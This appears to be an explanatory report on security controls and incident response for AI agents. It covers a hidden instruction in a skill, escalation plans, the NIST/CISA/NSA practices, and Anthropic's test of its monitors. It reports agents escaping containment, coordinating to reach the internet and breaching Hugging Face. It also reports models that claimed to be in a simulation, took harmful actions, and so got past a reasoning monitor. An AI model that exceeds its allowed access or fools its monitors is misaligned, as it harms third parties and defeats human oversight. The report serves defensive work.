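A reviewer who read the whole skill on Day 0 could have found the hidden instruction before the agent loaded it. The work is tedious because most skills are harmless. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, so even a reviewer who recognised every malicious skill would read about 627 skills on average to find one, which would take 157 hours at 15 minutes a skill. A company that installs ten skills a year can read them all, but a registry with thousands of uploads has to rely mostly on automated scanning.

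*Version pinning* means installing one exact version and ignoring updates until somebody approves them. It would have protected developers from the Amazon Q prompt, which arrived in a routine update, but it would not have helped in the hypothetical case, where the skill was hostile from the start. Amazon replaced its release within 31 hours, and PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions in about two and a half hours, so waiting two days before updating would have avoided both. The same wait delays security fixes, so a company needs a faster route for urgent ones. Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, and nobody found the hypothetical skill's instruction for seven weeks.

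On Day 12, the agent sent a credential to an address unrelated to its task. A rule requiring a person's approval could have stopped it, if the person read the request. A developer who sees 30 such requests a day, nearly all harmless, will soon approve them by habit. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, recommends limiting agents to a strict list of network destinations where possible. Such a list would have blocked the transfer without anyone's approval. It would also block some legitimate work, and agents can misuse a permitted destination, as OpenAI's test agents did with the package server.

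Someone also has to define the task before anyone can tell what falls outside it. The agencies advise operators to state the scope and any limits clearly in an agent's instructions. In the four incidents from Anthropic's security tests, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

A second model can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI's Codex has an optional auto-review mode in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

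If the first two controls fail, the token's lifetime determines how long a thief can use it. A 24-hour token would have expired by Day 13, almost four weeks before the theft, whereas a 30-day token issued on Day 11 would still have worked on Day 40. Short lifetimes cause no false alarms because nobody has to judge whether activity looks suspicious, but a long job can fail when its token expires. They also don't remove the skill, which could steal a new token each time it ran, and a fast attacker could use each token before it expired. Short lifetimes help most when exposed credentials go unnoticed for a while. The 14 working Hugging Face credentials that an OpenAI agent found on 10 July were in a public dataset, and day-long tokens would probably have expired before the agent found them.

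A company can also plant fake credentials as a trap, since nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. SANS, a security training organisation, says a careful human attacker may avoid such a trap, while an agent issuing thousands of commands could trigger it within the first hour. In the hypothetical case, the trap would have raised an alarm only if the skill took the fake token and the thief tried to use it, perhaps on Day 40.

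By Day 47 it is too late to prevent the theft, but staff can still copy the logs, revoke the token and stop the agent before the company loses anything else. They can do this quickly only if they already have permission. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency is urging advance authorisation and tighter access controls after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. But Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that responders who fail to grasp the scope of an incident could suspend systems more widely than necessary. A company with good traces could suspend only the agents that have the skill.

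Limiting what an agent can reach reduces reliance on all of these controls. When it announced the international guidance on agentic AI services, CISA advised organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that companies should extend an agent's access and autonomy in stages. If the agent had been unable to read saved credentials, it would have had no token to send on Day 12.

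### Escalating a precursor before anyone is hurt

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and people are reluctant to stop valuable work before anyone has lost anything. Under *severity-based escalation*, an organisation decides in advance who must respond to each kind of behaviour and how, based on how dangerous the behaviour is rather than how much damage it has done.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack contains a plan of this kind. It names three behaviours that may call for escalation: attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls. The response works as follows:

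1. Automated monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble.
2. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
3. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.
4. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

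OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and on tools that stop only certain workloads, agent types or tests.

The fourth step makes pausing the default. If this rule had applied to the 27 June alert, OpenAI would have expected its responders to pause the run. But the rule's effect depends largely on which alerts count as severe, and OpenAI was still working out the severity levels in August.

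The plan distinguishes between containing a training problem immediately, fixing it during the run and fixing it before the next run. The fix for one agent's failed attempt to get online, as on 8 May, might reasonably have waited until before the next run. Agents teaching one another how to reach the internet would have justified immediate containment.

In the hypothetical case, a sensible scale would log a new skill's installation without alerting anyone, but would page someone if a credential went to an unfamiliar address. That page would come on Day 12, leaving 28 days to revoke the token. If the alarm were false, someone would have spent minutes replacing the token.

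OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plenty of time if the team has to decide within 30 minutes. But staff had two weeks to act after the 27 June alert. Judging by this case, a rule about when to stop would have helped more than an earlier alarm.

### The ten practices from NIST, CISA and the NSA

The agencies' guidance of October 2026 is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. It uses the US government's current term for AI, "super intelligence", and groups its ten practices into five stages.

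| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and staff ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, retain and analyse evidence; mitigate and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

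On detection, NIST, NSA and CISA treat making monitors reliable as a separate task. They want organisations to set clear indicators and severity scores for incidents and near misses, rehearse their response, and give outsiders a way to report that an agent has affected them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other models.

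Hoefer describes the evidence practice as preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs and finding the root cause, followed by a report on the lessons. The guidance also provides channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

This document defines a *near miss* as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A company that followed the guidance could therefore record and report a precursor on the day it happened, without waiting to see whether harm followed. In its announcement, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that read only the announcement might leave out incidents that stayed inside its own systems, including the early events most useful for prevention.

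According to Johnson, the guidance calls for senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project. OpenAI's failed repair in July shows why this is a good rule for restarting. But waiting for an executive before pausing could use up the time gained by an early alert, so on-call staff need the power to pause first. The agencies do ask for mechanisms that can rapidly block or terminate an agent's activity.

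Companies will have to develop much of the detail themselves. The agencies ask for severity scores but list a scoring system as future work, so two developers could rate the same escape differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists monitoring, evidence collection and an update to NIST's general incident response guidance as future work.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, but developers are not required to follow them. An organisation in Hugging Face's position would still depend on the developer to notice what its agents had done and tell the organisation.

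### Anthropic's test of its monitors on past incidents

Anthropic tested whether several of its safeguards would have caught the incidents from its own security tests. The first three rows of the table list systems that can block an action as it happens. The last row lists a monitor that reads the transcript afterwards, including the model's reasoning.

| Safeguard | Result on the past incidents |
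|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Classifiers that block hacking, from the released model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions by coding agents working on their own | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

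The monitor in the last row missed the incident that most concerned Anthropic, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Newer models may make the same claim to a monitor. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is weaker evidence about how they would behave on the real internet.

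The hacking classifiers' perfect score overstates their usefulness, because the models were taking hacking tests and a classifier that blocks hacking would also have interfered with the permitted work. Developers commonly switch these safeguards off in such tests for that reason. To catch an escape during a hacking test, a monitor has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anyone else.

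Tests on known cases also tend to overstate how well a monitor will do in future, because the people who build a monitor after an incident know what it has to catch. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and it did not anticipate the incidents in its testing before release. The next failure may also be of a kind that nobody has tested for.

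Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes similar to the known ones may have happened over the summer. If so, the known cases are a small sample, and they were probably easier to detect than the rest.

Three incidents are too few to measure a detection rate. A monitor that catches half of such incidents has a one in eight chance of catching all three.

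Testing the monitor only on incidents also does not measure how often it would flag harmless work. When real precursors are rare, this false alarm rate largely determines whether the monitor is usable.

### How many alerts it takes to find one precursor

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a month, and ten contain a real precursor, such as a credential sent to an unfamiliar address. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the real precursors and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

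The monitor raises eight correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so staff review about 126 alerts for each precursor they find. At ten minutes an alert, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours, roughly a month's full-time work for one person.

| Assumption changed | Precursors caught | False alerts | Alerts per precursor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1,000 | 126 |
| Monitor catches every precursor | 10 | 1,000 | 101 |
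| Monitor wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 8 | 100 | 13.5 |
| Only one run contains a precursor | 0.8 on average | 1,000 | 1,251 |

Cutting false alarms by 90% reduces the work per precursor by almost 90%, while catching every precursor reduces it by only 20%. A developer that publishes only its improvements in catching precursors leaves out the kind of improvement that matters more to the people reading the alerts.

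Real searches can have far lower yields. Anthropic's broad scan found one serious incident for every 2.3 million transcripts it flagged, though its flags were much less specific than a monitor's alerts. Spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests because of the volume of data. The agencies' advice not to rely on AI alone is therefore practical only if software first reduces the alerts to a number that people can read.

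#### Whether early intervention is worth the alerts

At $100 an hour, reviewing 126 alerts costs $2,100. If one precursor in 50 would otherwise lead to a loss, and catching it always prevents that loss, the company spends $105,000 per loss prevented, and the reviews pay for themselves if the average loss costs more than that. If precursors are ten times rarer, the break-even point rises to just over $1 million. A company whose agents can reach customer records may well accept that figure, but one whose agents only format documents probably shouldn't accept even $105,000.

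This calculation assumes that staff recognise every real precursor the monitor flags. But people who have dismissed a hundred false alerts tend to read the next one less carefully, which is called *alert fatigue*. Suppose fatigue makes the reviewers of the 1,008 alerts miss half of the real precursors, so that they find four. A stricter monitor might catch only six of the ten precursors but wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless runs, giving 106 alerts. If reviewers with fewer alerts to read recognise nine in ten of the real precursors, they find more than five, so the stricter monitor would prevent more harm even though it catches fewer precursors.

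Alert fatigue doesn't explain every missed warning. Fewer alerts would probably not have changed the advice OpenAI's responders gave on 27 June, but a rule to pause might have.

Pausing a run can also be much less of a burden than reviewing it. If all 1,008 alerts in the first example paused a run for 30 minutes, the agents would lose 504 hours, or about 0.5% of their working time if runs last an hour on average. A company could therefore pause runs automatically on many alerts and page a person only for the severe ones, as long as the paused work can wait. Stopping an agent halfway through a payment or a database change may do damage, so its designers need to choose safe stopping points beforehand.

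An incident with several precursors gives even a weak monitor several opportunities to catch it. If the monitor has a 40% chance of catching each of five precursors, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one. This holds only if the detections are independent, and they often won't be. A monitor that passes one precursor because the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation will probably pass the other four for the same reason, so adding a second monitor that doesn't see the reasoning may give more protection than improving the first.
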